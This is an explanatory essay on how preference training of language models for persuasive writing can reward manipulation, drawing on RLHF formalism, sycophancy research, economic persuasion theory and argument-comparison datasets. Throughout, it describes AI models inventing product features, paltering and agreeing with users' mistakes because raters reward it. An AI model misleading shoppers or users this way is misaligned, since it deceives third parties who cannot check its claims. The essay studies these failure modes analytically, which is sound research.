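# Preference feedback on persuasive writing and the reward for manipulation

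## What preference feedback is and when persuasion becomes manipulation

Preference feedback is a way of training a language model on people's judgments about which of two texts is better. Developers adopted it because many qualities people want in a text, such as clarity or tact, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a scoring model to the judgments, then trains the language model to write texts that score well. The method is awkward to apply to persuasive writing, such as advertisements, campaign messages and advocacy, because a text may win a comparison simply by being persuasive, and a false or slanted text can be very persuasive.

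Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a short advertisement for a phone case. The owner's notes mention a slim shape, four colours and a raised edge around the camera, but not the material, which is a hard plastic called polycarbonate. The model writes two drafts. The first reads, "A slim case in four colours, with a raised edge to keep your camera off the table." The second reads, "Wrap your phone in soft, shock-absorbing silicone that shrugs off every drop." The second draft is livelier, but the model made up the silicone. Researchers who trained models on the choices of simulated shoppers got an invented silicone phone case of just this kind.

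### From one judgment to a trained model

A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads the request and both drafts and picks one. This choice is called a pairwise preference. The record contains only the request, the two drafts and which one the rater picked. Unless the developer asks for reasons, a rater who enjoyed the rhythm of the silicone draft and a rater who wanted a silicone case produce the same record.

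The developer collects a great many of these marks and fits a reward model to them, meaning a model that can give any text a score. The usual bridge from marks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set it out with x for the request, y and y′ for the two drafts, and r for the score:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

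The probability that a rater prefers draft y to draft y′ depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as y's lead grows. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the formula makes the recorded judgments as likely as possible. If 70 raters out of 100 pick the silicone draft, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in its favour.

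The formula has no term for the phone case itself, so the case's material affects the score only to the extent that raters knew and cared about it. The reward model also scores texts that nobody has compared. If raters tend to prefer phone case advertisements with vivid physical detail, such detail will probably also raise the score of a suitcase advertisement, whether or not the suitcase has the features described.

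The developer then trains the language model against these scores. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The left-hand term is the average score of the texts that the model π writes. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting away from π_base, the model before this training. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, and a larger β weakens the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each text's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one.

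Suppose the model wrote the two drafts equally often before training. With a gap of 0.85 and β = 1, the silicone draft makes up 70% of the output after training, which matches its share of the votes. With β = 3 it reaches about 93%, and with β = 5 almost 99%. Real training only approximates this ideal solution, but it can still turn a 70–30 split among raters into near-unanimity in what the model writes.

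Best-of-N has a similar effect without changing the model. The developer draws N drafts for the same request, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one draft in ten mentions an invented material, and these drafts always outscore the others. An owner who receives a single draft sees an invented material 10% of the time. Selection alone raises this to 34% with the best of 4 drafts and 81% with the best of 16.

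Either kind of pressure favours whatever correlates with high scores among the model's original drafts, which need not be falsehood. Shapira and colleagues state this condition exactly, as a covariance. If raters reliably marked down invented material, the same pressure would remove it.

### Who judges, and what the judge can check

So a lot depends on who the rater is. The client who ordered the text is in the best position to check it. The shop owner can examine the case and see that it isn't silicone. An owner who worries about returns and angry reviews will delete the word. But the owner also wants sales, and may leave it in. The owner also can't check some things, chiefly how strangers will react to the advertisement. And many clients know less than this one. For example, an agency with forty products may never have handled any of them.

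The target, the shopper the advertisement addresses, is the authority on whether it appeals to her, but she cannot tell from the text what the case is made of. She finds out when the parcel arrives, well after her click was recorded as her judgment, and she may never find out whether the case "shrugs off every drop". *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 1,200 virtual marketplace scenarios in which the shopper is similarly uninformed. The assistant sees all or part of a table of eight attributes for each product, while the shopper can directly observe only the price. A shopper's satisfaction at the end of such a conversation is a poor guide to whether the assistant told the truth.

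A third party, such as a paid annotator or a second model, has no stake in the sale and can catch contradictions, clumsy phrasing and obviously absurd claims. A careful annotator who has the owner's notes couldn't tell from them that the case is polycarbonate, but could notice that they don't mention silicone. That should be enough to reject the draft, but only if the instructions make unsupported claims a reason for rejection. An annotator told only to pick the better advertisement may well choose a different winner than one told to pick the better advertisement that stays within the notes.

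The choice of judge is linked to what the developer decides to reward. An approval reward is based on the satisfaction of the user who asked for the message, in this example the owner's thumbs-up. A choice reward goes to the message that an audience picks, clicks, buys from or votes for. A belief-change reward is based on the measured or predicted shift in a target's opinion. For example, a researcher could ask shoppers to rate from 0 to 100 how well the case would protect a phone, before and after they read the advertisement, and reward the difference.

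An advertisement can easily earn one of these rewards without earning the others. The owner may love a pun that sells nothing. A shopper may find one of two advertisements more convincing without changing her opinion of the case, in which case the advertisement has perceived persuasiveness but hasn't actually persuaded her. Or she may buy the case because it's green and cheap, without forming any new belief.

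Belief change is no safer than the other measures in this example, though it looks the most rigorous because it tracks what happened in the reader's head. Shoppers who read the silicone draft may well raise their estimate of how much protection the case offers, and that higher estimate is false. To tell whether readers have learned something or been misled, somebody has to compare their new belief with the protection the case actually provides. None of these rewards includes that comparison unless the developer adds it.

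### Persuasion, manipulation and what lies between

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Telling a shopper "In our tests this case survived twenty drops from table height" is persuasion, and if the tests took place, it is a good kind because it gives her a reason relevant to her decision.

Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or by bypassing their judgment. It can happen without any false statements. For example, an advertisement for a phone case might show a crying child who can't reach her mother because the mother's phone is smashed. Every word in the ad could be accurate, but it would still persuade mainly through fear that is far out of proportion to what a phone case can prevent.

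To lie is to assert something one believes to be false so that somebody else will believe it. If the owner's notes had specified polycarbonate and the writer had put silicone anyway, that would clearly be a lie, at least for a human writer. In the example, the notes didn't mention the material, so "unverified claim" is a better description. Liang and colleagues use that term for confident statements without evidence or support, and they classify such claims as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They also argue that a model can be a bullshitter in the full sense, because one can examine which outcomes it prioritises and how it internally represents reality. Others whom they cite tie the concept to the intent of a model's designers instead. This disagreement matters little to the shopper, who ends up with the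 wrong idea about the case either way. "Misleading claim" is a more useful term for her because it covers statements that are false, unsupported, or true but likely to create a false belief.

Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, accounts for much of what falls under "true but likely to create a false belief". The claim that this case is "made from the same material as riot shields" is true, because riot shields are made from polycarbonate, but it suggests a strength that a millimetre of polycarbonate doesn't have. Liang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that describes an investment fund's strong historical returns but omits the high risks. Fact-checking either text sentence by sentence would find no errors.

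Puffery is vague praise that the law does not treat as a factual claim, such as "the best-looking case you'll ever own". The closest category in the taxonomy of *Machine Bullshit* is empty rhetoric, which the paper illustrates with a red car that combines "style, charm, and adventure". The two overlap, but puffery is a legal category that depends on whether a sensible buyer would rely on the words, while empty rhetoric describes text with no content. "Military-grade" is hard to classify because one buyer takes it as ordinary boasting and another takes it as the result of a test.

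People don't agree much about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Liang and colleagues ran two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, in which people judged texts against the paper's categories. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. A language model given the same task matched the majority judgement 70% to 90% of the time, and it matched every judgement on which at least 80% of the people agreed. Some cases are therefore clear, but a developer who tells raters only to "penalise manipulation" should expect noisy data.

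### Is a commissioned text an assertion at all?

A reasonable objection to calling one-sided copy dishonest is that persuasive text written on request isn't the writer's sincere assertion. This might be called the genre argument. A barrister giving a closing speech isn't stating a private opinion, and neither is a debating team arguing its case or a ghostwriter drafting an op-ed. Likewise, an advertisement that doesn't mention a rival's cheaper phone case breaks no promise.

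OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes several examples of permitted persuasion. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should write it, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. If a user says taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, it should make a case for taxes. OpenAI comments on this example that "most persuasion is permitted by request". OpenAI would even have the model argue that Stalin was a good leader, though the sample answer begins by acknowledging the millions of deaths under his regime.

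This seems right for the tax example, where the person who asks for the argument is also its target and knows it is one-sided because she requested it that way. But in the phone case, the owner makes the request and the shopper reads the result. She never saw the instructions, and she may take the factual claims at face value. The owner can't waive the shopper's interest in the truth. OpenAI concedes a version of this problem in another example, where a developer has set up an assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The company notes that the end user may not know about the override, but it allows the practice, with a warning that some forms of intentional deception breach its usage policies.

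A defender of the genre argument can point out that shoppers know what advertisements are and discount them accordingly. But shoppers surely don't discount every claim equally. Hardly anyone believes "the best-looking case you'll ever own", but most people believe an advertisement about which phone the case fits, because that's how they find out. Claims about the material are like claims about fit. So the genre can excuse tone, emphasis and silence about competitors, but it can't excuse misleading shoppers about the silicone.

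Paltering is harder to judge because it consists of selecting true statements, and the genre permits selection. The deciding question is probably whether a reader who knows she is looking at an advertisement would still come away with a false belief. Answering it requires evidence about readers, not just a study of the riot-shield line.

Even if the genre argument is entirely right, the training problem remains. The argument is about blame for a single text, but a reward acts on thousands of texts at once. If invented materials raise the reward, the model will write more of them, however people classify each one.

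### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's written rules do cover the shopper. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI instructs its models not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" by default, either by false statements or by deliberate omissions. The rule has what OpenAI calls user-level authority, so a user or developer can override it with an explicit instruction but not by implication. A bare request for an advertisement for the phone case therefore doesn't permit the model to say the case is silicone. If the owner types "say it's silicone", that explicit instruction overrides the default, although OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies.

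OpenAI's rules cover omissions less consistently. They address withholding information that would materially change *the user's* understanding of the truth. Read literally, this protects the owner, who is the user, while the shopper has to rely on the general rule against misleading third parties. A separate rule forbids steering people through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. But that rule applies to the user, and to cases where the model pursues its own agenda, whereas an advertisement serves the owner's agenda. OpenAI also has a red line, which no customer can override, against using its models for targeted or scaled manipulation. A million individually tailored phone-case advertisements might come near that line, though a single one hardly does.

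OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 and regrouped it under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did so because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the honesty value, a model should give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts, and under the agency value, it should leave people better able to understand things and to decide and act on their own. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model may still take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should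 also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines are the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules, so the answer about the phone case probably doesn't change. He also quotes a passage relevant to approval rewards, in which OpenAI warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its capabilities where people most need them. The passage asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. For the shop owner, that could mean a reminder that customers who ordered silicone will send back hard plastic. This is a good reason to flag the claim, but it is based on the owner's interests rather than the shopper's.

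Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution instead of this type of rulebook. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the revision has, if anything, made the two approaches more different. A document built around character presumably leaves more to the model's judgment in a case like the phone advertisement.

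Both kinds of document describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but training has to produce that behavior. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. If raters can't tell silicone from polycarbonate, training on their preferences will do little to teach a model not to mislead third parties, and may teach it to mislead them.

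## Formal models of when a persuasion reward favours misleading text

Whether preference training makes a model more misleading depends on which drafts raters prefer and on how strongly the developer trains the model toward them. Shapira and colleagues work out how these two factors combine. They study sycophancy, defined as agreement with a false belief that the user has revealed, and don't discuss advertising. But their first theorem covers any trait that a text either has or lacks, so the same algebra applies if the trait is "contains an invented product feature". They don't claim this extension themselves, and the phone-case percentages below are hypothetical figures that illustrate the algebra.

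### How training changes the mix of drafts

Ideal training multiplies each draft's original probability by its weight, e^(βr), and divides by Z, the average weight across the base model's drafts. This changes how often each draft appears but adds no new ones.

Let g equal 1 for a misleading draft and 0 for an honest one, so that the average of g is the misleading share of the output. Shapira and colleagues prove that

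share after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the base model's drafts. Z is always positive, so the misleading share rises exactly when misleading drafts carry more weight on average than honest ones. Raters need not like inventions for this to happen. If invented details tend to turn up in livelier sentences, and raters like lively sentences, the covariance is positive all the same.

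The exponential makes the result sensitive to β. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and only each group's average score matters. When β is large, a few top-scoring drafts dominate, so a group with a lower average score can still make up most of the output if it contains those drafts.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with e^(βr)/Z replaced by N·U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the base model's drafts that score no higher than the draft in question. This formula depends only on rank, so a misleading draft that narrowly outscores the honest ones gains as much as one that outscores them by a wide margin.

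### From raters' choices to a tilted reward

The reward model gets its scores from comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt back to one kind of comparison, the mixed pair. In the advertising version, a mixed pair consists of one misleading draft and one honest draft. Comparing two honest drafts can't tell the reward model whether honesty is worth more or less than invention. The authors summarise the mixed pairs in a bias statistic:

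B = the average, over mixed pairs, of ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that raters prefer the misleading draft. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, B equals the difference between the average scores of the two groups. A positive B then means weak pressure will increase the share of misleading drafts.

B is an average of log-odds, not a win rate. A draft that wins 60% of its comparisons has log-odds of 0.41, while one that wins 2% has log-odds of −3.89, so a single draft of the second kind outweighs nine of the first.

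Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Raters might prefer a funny draft to a vivid one, the vivid one to a precise one, and the precise one to the funny one, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case in which B is positive but the learned scores favour the other group. They also prove a margin of error within which B still predicts which group scores higher. If all true and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.41 guarantees a higher average score for misleading drafts as long as the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

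### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the base model's drafts for the phone case contain an invented feature, and raters pick such a draft over an honest one 60% of the time. Suppose also that all misleading drafts have the same score, and so do all honest ones. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and each misleading draft carries 1.5^β times the weight of an honest one. After training, the misleading share is

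0.1 · 1.5^β / (0.1 · 1.5^β + 0.9)

which comes to 14% at β = 1 and 46% at β = 5. A mild preference among raters has turned an occasional fault into something close to a coin toss.

The base model's share of misleading drafts matters a great deal. A base model that invents a feature in one of every thousand drafts would still do so in fewer than one in a hundred at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy. If a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user thinks, there is little sycophancy for training to amplify.

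Best-of-N selection favours misleading text more strongly. Every misleading draft outscores every honest one in this example, so the selected draft is again misleading 34% of the time with 4 drafts and 81% of the time with 16. These figures would be the same whether raters preferred the inventions 51% or 99% of the time. In practice the effect is weaker, because a well-written honest draft outscores a clumsy false one.

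### How much detection helps

Suppose instead that one misleading draft in ten contains a blunder that raters catch, such as a claim that a product priced like plastic is solid gold, and that raters choose those drafts only 2% of the time. The other nine still win 60% of their comparisons. Misleading drafts then win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but their average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.892, or about −0.02. If the pressure is weak enough, the misleading share will fall even though raters usually prefer the misleading draft.

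The reversal is real but tiny. It lasts only until β reaches about 0.03, and the share falls by less than 0.002 percentage points. The share is 13% by β = 1 and 43% by β = 5, because training has removed the solid-gold cases and made the plausible silicone ones more common.

It also matters whether detection depends on the draft or on the rater. Suppose instead that one rater in ten spots every invention and the rest spot none. Misleading drafts again win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but now each one has the same 54% chance of winning, and the average log-odds is +0.17. Judged by B, this looks worse than detection that depends on the draft, but under realistic pressure it is better because every misleading draft is penalised.

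| What raters catch | Misleading drafts win | Average log-odds | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 5 | Share with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | +0.41 | 14% | 46% | 81% |
| One misleading draft in ten | 54% | −0.02 | 13% | 43% | 78% |
| Every misleading draft, but only one rater in ten does so | 54% | +0.17 | 12% | 21% | 81% |

If raters catch only certain misleading drafts, they must catch about 34% of them at β = 1 and 87% at β = 5 to keep the share of misleading drafts from rising. If some raters spot every invention, it is enough for slightly more than 17% of raters to be that careful. Honest drafts would then win most comparisons against each misleading draft, so any amount of pressure would favour them. A developer should therefore worry most about inventions that no rater can recognise, such as a made-up material for an unseen phone case.

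Strong pressure can also favour honesty. In another construction by Shapira and colleagues, every response with the bad trait scores 1, while most good responses score 0 and a few score very highly. Suppose one honest advertisement in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. At β = 1 the misleading share rises from 10% to 11%. At β = 2 it falls to 0.4%, because the high-scoring honest advertisements make up nearly all of the output. A test at one level of pressure may therefore mispredict the direction of the effect at another.

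### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to a correct answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle turns to fat without exercise and guesses that it does. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

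Agreement got the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. Correction usually scored at least as well as agreement, so these results don't support a general rule that preference data reward falsehood.

Best-of-N was then applied to fresh responses from a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell on prompts where they favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though comparing two checkpoints can't establish much about other training runs.

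The main weakness is that the agreeing and correcting responses may also have differed in style. The agreeing responses came from an instruction to support the user, and the correcting ones from an instruction to put accuracy first. The agreeing responses may have been warmer or more assertive, and the comparison didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the 30% to 40% may therefore reflect a preference for encouragement. The best-of-N test partly addresses this concern, because its responses came from ordinary sampling and still shifted in the predicted direction.

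The proofs also assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, whereas a real reward model has errors that training can exploit. The reward models tested were much smaller than those developers often use. The paper derives a penalty that would stop sycophancy from increasing, but does not test its effect in actual training. The test used trivia questions, whose answers a diligent rater can look up, but many claims in an advertisement can't be checked that way.

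Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the reward will be more sycophantic if the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses, because a rater who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the response that shares it. They expect separate raters to weaken this effect. In advertising, the conjecture applies best to a shop owner who sincerely believes that the polycarbonate case is silicone and will reject the accurate draft as a mistake. For an owner who knows her stock, using a separate rater could easily be wrong, since she is the one rater able to catch a false claim about the material. Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, even for sycophancy.

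### When lying costs nothing

The analysis so far takes the raters' choices as given. Economists have long studied how a reader should respond to someone who wants something from her, and their answers show when misleading text would win her choice. Most of the theory, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, deals with two extremes. In "cheap talk", a sender can say anything at no direct cost, and nobody can verify it. In "verifiable disclosure", a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Advertising falls between the two.

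The classic model of cheap talk is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An informed sender writes to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and interprets the message accordingly. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more the sender reveals in the most informative equilibrium.

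In a simple version in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender always wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount. Suppose a phone case's toughness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller wants the shopper to overestimate it by 10 points. The best the two can do is use two messages, "basic" for cases below 30 and "tough" for the rest. The shopper guesses 15 if she reads "basic" and 65 if she reads "tough". A seller whose case rates exactly 30 wants her to guess 40, which is halfway between, so he has no reason to prefer either word. Finer distinctions would fail because sellers near each boundary would exaggerate. If the seller wanted an overestimate of 25 points or more, even two messages would carry no information.

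The problem is worse with an ordinary shop owner, who wants the sale however tough the case is. According to the same lecture notes, a sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth must, in any equilibrium, be indifferent among all the messages he actually sends. If he always gains from a higher estimate, every message must leave the shopper with the same estimate, so she learns nothing when he says "tough".

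A choice reward has this structure, because a click counts the same whether the case is silicone or polycarbonate. But if shoppers were fully sceptical, the word "silicone" wouldn't increase the reward. The 60% win rate in the worked example therefore requires raters who take at least some claims at face value, or who judge the writing without asking whether it's true. In the cheap-talk model, honesty fails because claims carry no penalty and can't be verified, and lying fails too because everyone knows this. In preference training, claims can also carry no penalty and be unverifiable, but raters may not know it.

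### When the seller can stay silent but cannot lie

Claims are much more useful when a buyer can check them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may be vague about it, but any statement he makes must be true. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to disclose the number.

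Grossman deliberately leaves out repeat business, so reputation plays no role in his model. Honesty is profitable because verification after the sale is free and public, and because buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. He excludes vague boasts, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody could verify them. When quality is too hard to describe, a warranty can serve the same purpose, because buyers have reason to suspect a seller who offers less than a full guarantee against breakdown. A pairwise preference has no equivalent of the warranty, because the record is complete once the rater picks the silicone draft, and no later refund reduces the draft's score.

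*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, she assumes it is unfavourable, so he discloses everything relevant.

Milgrom then changes one assumption, so that the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit within that limit. If the phone case has ten test results and the advertisement has room for three, the shopper reads the best three. She knows this and discounts the other seven accordingly, so she isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from all ten.

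In the disclosure models, a sceptical buyer treats silence as bad news, which is sensible because the seller knows his product and can't lie. The same scepticism is risky when the writer is a language model, which may be working from incomplete notes and not know, for example, what a product's case is made of. If raters mark down a draft for not mentioning the material, they push the model to name one, and nothing in the reward prevents it from making one up. Scepticism about omissions therefore helps only alongside some check on what the model adds. A buyer who thinks the seller might not know has less reason to treat silence as bad news. Milgrom suggests modelling that kind of uncertainty but doesn't pursue it.

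### Rivals and returning customers

Competition can reduce how much a buyer has to infer. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that when several informed parties have sufficiently opposed interests and can report only verifiable facts, even a naive reader may reach the right decision, because each party gains by revealing what another hides. The shopper needn't infer that the case is hard plastic if a rival silicone brand has a reason to mention it.

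A pairwise comparison lacks the opposing interests that this sort of competition depends on, because both drafts promote the same phone case for the same owner. Neither draft is rewarded for exposing what the other conceals, so the comparison selects the more persuasive draft without testing its claims about the product. Training with an opponent would change that, at least if the opponent knew the facts.

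Competition also matters when sellers have personal information about buyers. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* models senders who use this information to decide what to disclose. Both sides can benefit, as when a cyclist learns about a product's grip and a photographer about its raised camera edge. Privacy rules that require consent help receivers only if competition is weak or lopsided, receivers are unwary, and firms can charge different people different prices. A language model that tailors every advertisement to its reader would make such selection easy, even if it wrote nothing false.

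Returning customers provide another check. LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* describes the economist Phillip Nelson's 1974 distinction between search characteristics, which buyers can assess by inspecting a product before the sale, and experience characteristics, which they learn about only by using it. For example, buyers can see a phone case's colour in a shop, but they have to use the case to learn how well it resists drops. Nelson argued that for experience characteristics, heavy advertising can itself be a sign of quality, because a good product brings customers back and its maker therefore has more to gain from attracting them the first time.

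The length of time over which a developer measures the reward therefore matters. Suppose an honest advertisement sells 100 cases and 40% of buyers return for a second, giving 140 sales. The silicone version sells 120, but only 10% return, giving 132. A reward based on first sales favours the silicone version by 20 cases, while one that includes repeat sales favours the honest advertisement by 8. Counting repeat sales wouldn't help with a product that people buy only once, or with a false claim that buyers never discover is false. Campaign messages have no obvious equivalent of a repeat sale, because their readers rarely find out which promises about a policy came true.

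### Persuading with the truth

A developer may not be able to solve the problem just by forbidding false statements. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can benefit from choosing what a reader finds out, even if every report is accurate and the reader is perfectly rational.

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely, so without evidence she always acquits. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its result honestly. A perfect investigation would give him a 30% conviction rate. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates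 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge knows that an incriminating result means guilt is 50% likely, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants.

The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, and her 50% belief is correct. But the evidence doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the evidence, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. Full information would have let her get all 100 right.

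The seller of the phone case could do the same with a drop test. Suppose 30% of cases on the market are tough, and shoppers buy a case if they think it is at least 50% likely to be tough. The industry chooses a test easy enough that all the tough cases pass, and so do three-sevenths of the fragile ones. "Passed our drop test" is then always true. A rational shopper who knows how easy the test is will think a case that passed is 50% likely to be tough and, like the judge, will be just persuaded. A shopper who assumes the test is harder is misled by a true statement, which is paltering.

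Kamenica and Gentzkow's key assumption is that the sender can't distort or conceal the result of his investigation once he has it. He influences the receiver earlier, when he chooses what to investigate. This is also why, unlike in cheap talk, bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce communication in their model.

The model's only restriction on the judge's beliefs after an investigation is that they must average out to her starting belief. Here she believes guilt is 50% likely in 60% of cases and impossible in the other 40%, which averages to her starting belief of 30%. The prosecutor benefits because the judge convicts only when her belief in guilt reaches a threshold. If his reward rose in direct proportion to her belief, no investigation would increase it on average.

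If readers update rationally from accurate starting beliefs, a reward proportional to their movement toward a claim should average zero over many claims, because evidence that raises their belief in some cases must balance evidence that lowers it in others. A model whose average reward stays positive may be correcting readers who started out wrong or exploiting readers who don't allow for one-sided evidence, and the size of the reward doesn't show which.

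### Language models in persuasion games

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned this theory into a test and a training environment. They took claims from debate and opinion datasets and had one language model, the sender, argue for each claim to another, the receiver. The receiver gave its stance on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Across 475 claims, DeepSeek-R1, the strongest sender in the study, moved a small Llama receiver's stance by 0.23 points in a single round and by 1.27 points over three rounds.

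They then used reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama sender. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, but with a single round it rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Against a Mistral receiver not used in training, the sender's result over three rounds improved from 1.34 points to as much as 1.67, so the improvement wasn't limited to one receiver.

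The results are harder to interpret because the two receivers responded so differently. Before any training, the same small sender moved Mistral by 1.21 points in one round and Llama by essentially nothing, which suggests that Mistral will agree with almost anybody. These shifts look more like pliability than like the average movement in one direction that rounding to a seven-point scale could produce in a rational receiver. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models aren't perfectly rational receivers. They also had 45 people review 149 conversations, and concluded that the Llama receiver's shifts were reasonable in direction and size. This supports using Llama as a stand-in for people, but the review didn't measure whether the messages would have persuaded the reviewers themselves.

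The reward matters more for honesty. It is a belief-change reward with no term for accuracy, so it depends on the receiver's final stance, whatever the true state of the world. Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does guarantee truthfulness, because the prosecutor must report whatever he finds, but the trained sender's reward includes no such rule. The sender sees the state and can then write any text, which is closer to cheap talk.

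When Cheng and You had a language model classify the senders' strategies, the most common were evidence, credibility and impact. Those labels describe the form of an argument, so an invented statistic would count as evidence just as a real one would. To make the game match the theory, a developer would have to enforce the missing rule, for instance by giving the sender a fixed set of documents and withholding the reward from any message that misreports them. The sender could still select only the most flattering parts of those documents.

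## What raters reward when they compare two texts

Researchers have built several large collections of people's choices between persuasive texts, including arguments, advertisements, headlines and tweets. Six of the main collections don't record whether the winning text was true, so they can't be used to calculate measures such as the mixed-pair bias statistic, which requires knowing which text in each pair misleads. They can still show what people respond to, and a few of their details hint at how people treat falsehood.

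### Arguments and persuasive style

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, made 16,927 pairs of short comments from two debate websites, with both comments in a pair arguing for the same side. Five crowd workers judged each pair, choosing the more convincing comment or calling a tie. They were instructed not to judge the truth of the proposition and to set aside their own position. "Proposition" may have meant only the side under debate, but a worker could easily have taken it to include the facts in the comments.

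Workers also had to give a reason for each choice, which is rare in preference data. In one pair, a comment in favour of compulsory physical education claimed that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from a lack of physical activity. The other comment mostly insulted the children of rich parents. Four of the five workers chose the comment with the death toll, and one explained that it "uses statistics, and doesn't make assumptions". The fifth called it a tie because neither comment cited evidence. None of the five workers questioned the accuracy of the number in their reasons.

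In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM collected judgments on 14,000 pairs of arguments, again with both on the same side. They asked workers which argument most people would prefer as support for the position. Strictly speaking, a worker who spots a false claim in an argument should still vote for that argument if they expect everyone else to miss the claim and prefer it.

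Toledo and colleagues found 892 sets of three arguments in which workers had compared every pair, and the preferences formed a consistent ranking in 96% of them. Habernal and Gurevych also found that convincingness behaves much like a ranking once ties are excluded. Cycles, which Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce, therefore seem to be rare for arguments, and a reward model should be able to learn these preferences fairly well. But careless raters can also be consistent, and if they reliably favour whichever comment contains a number, the reward model will learn to favour numbers.

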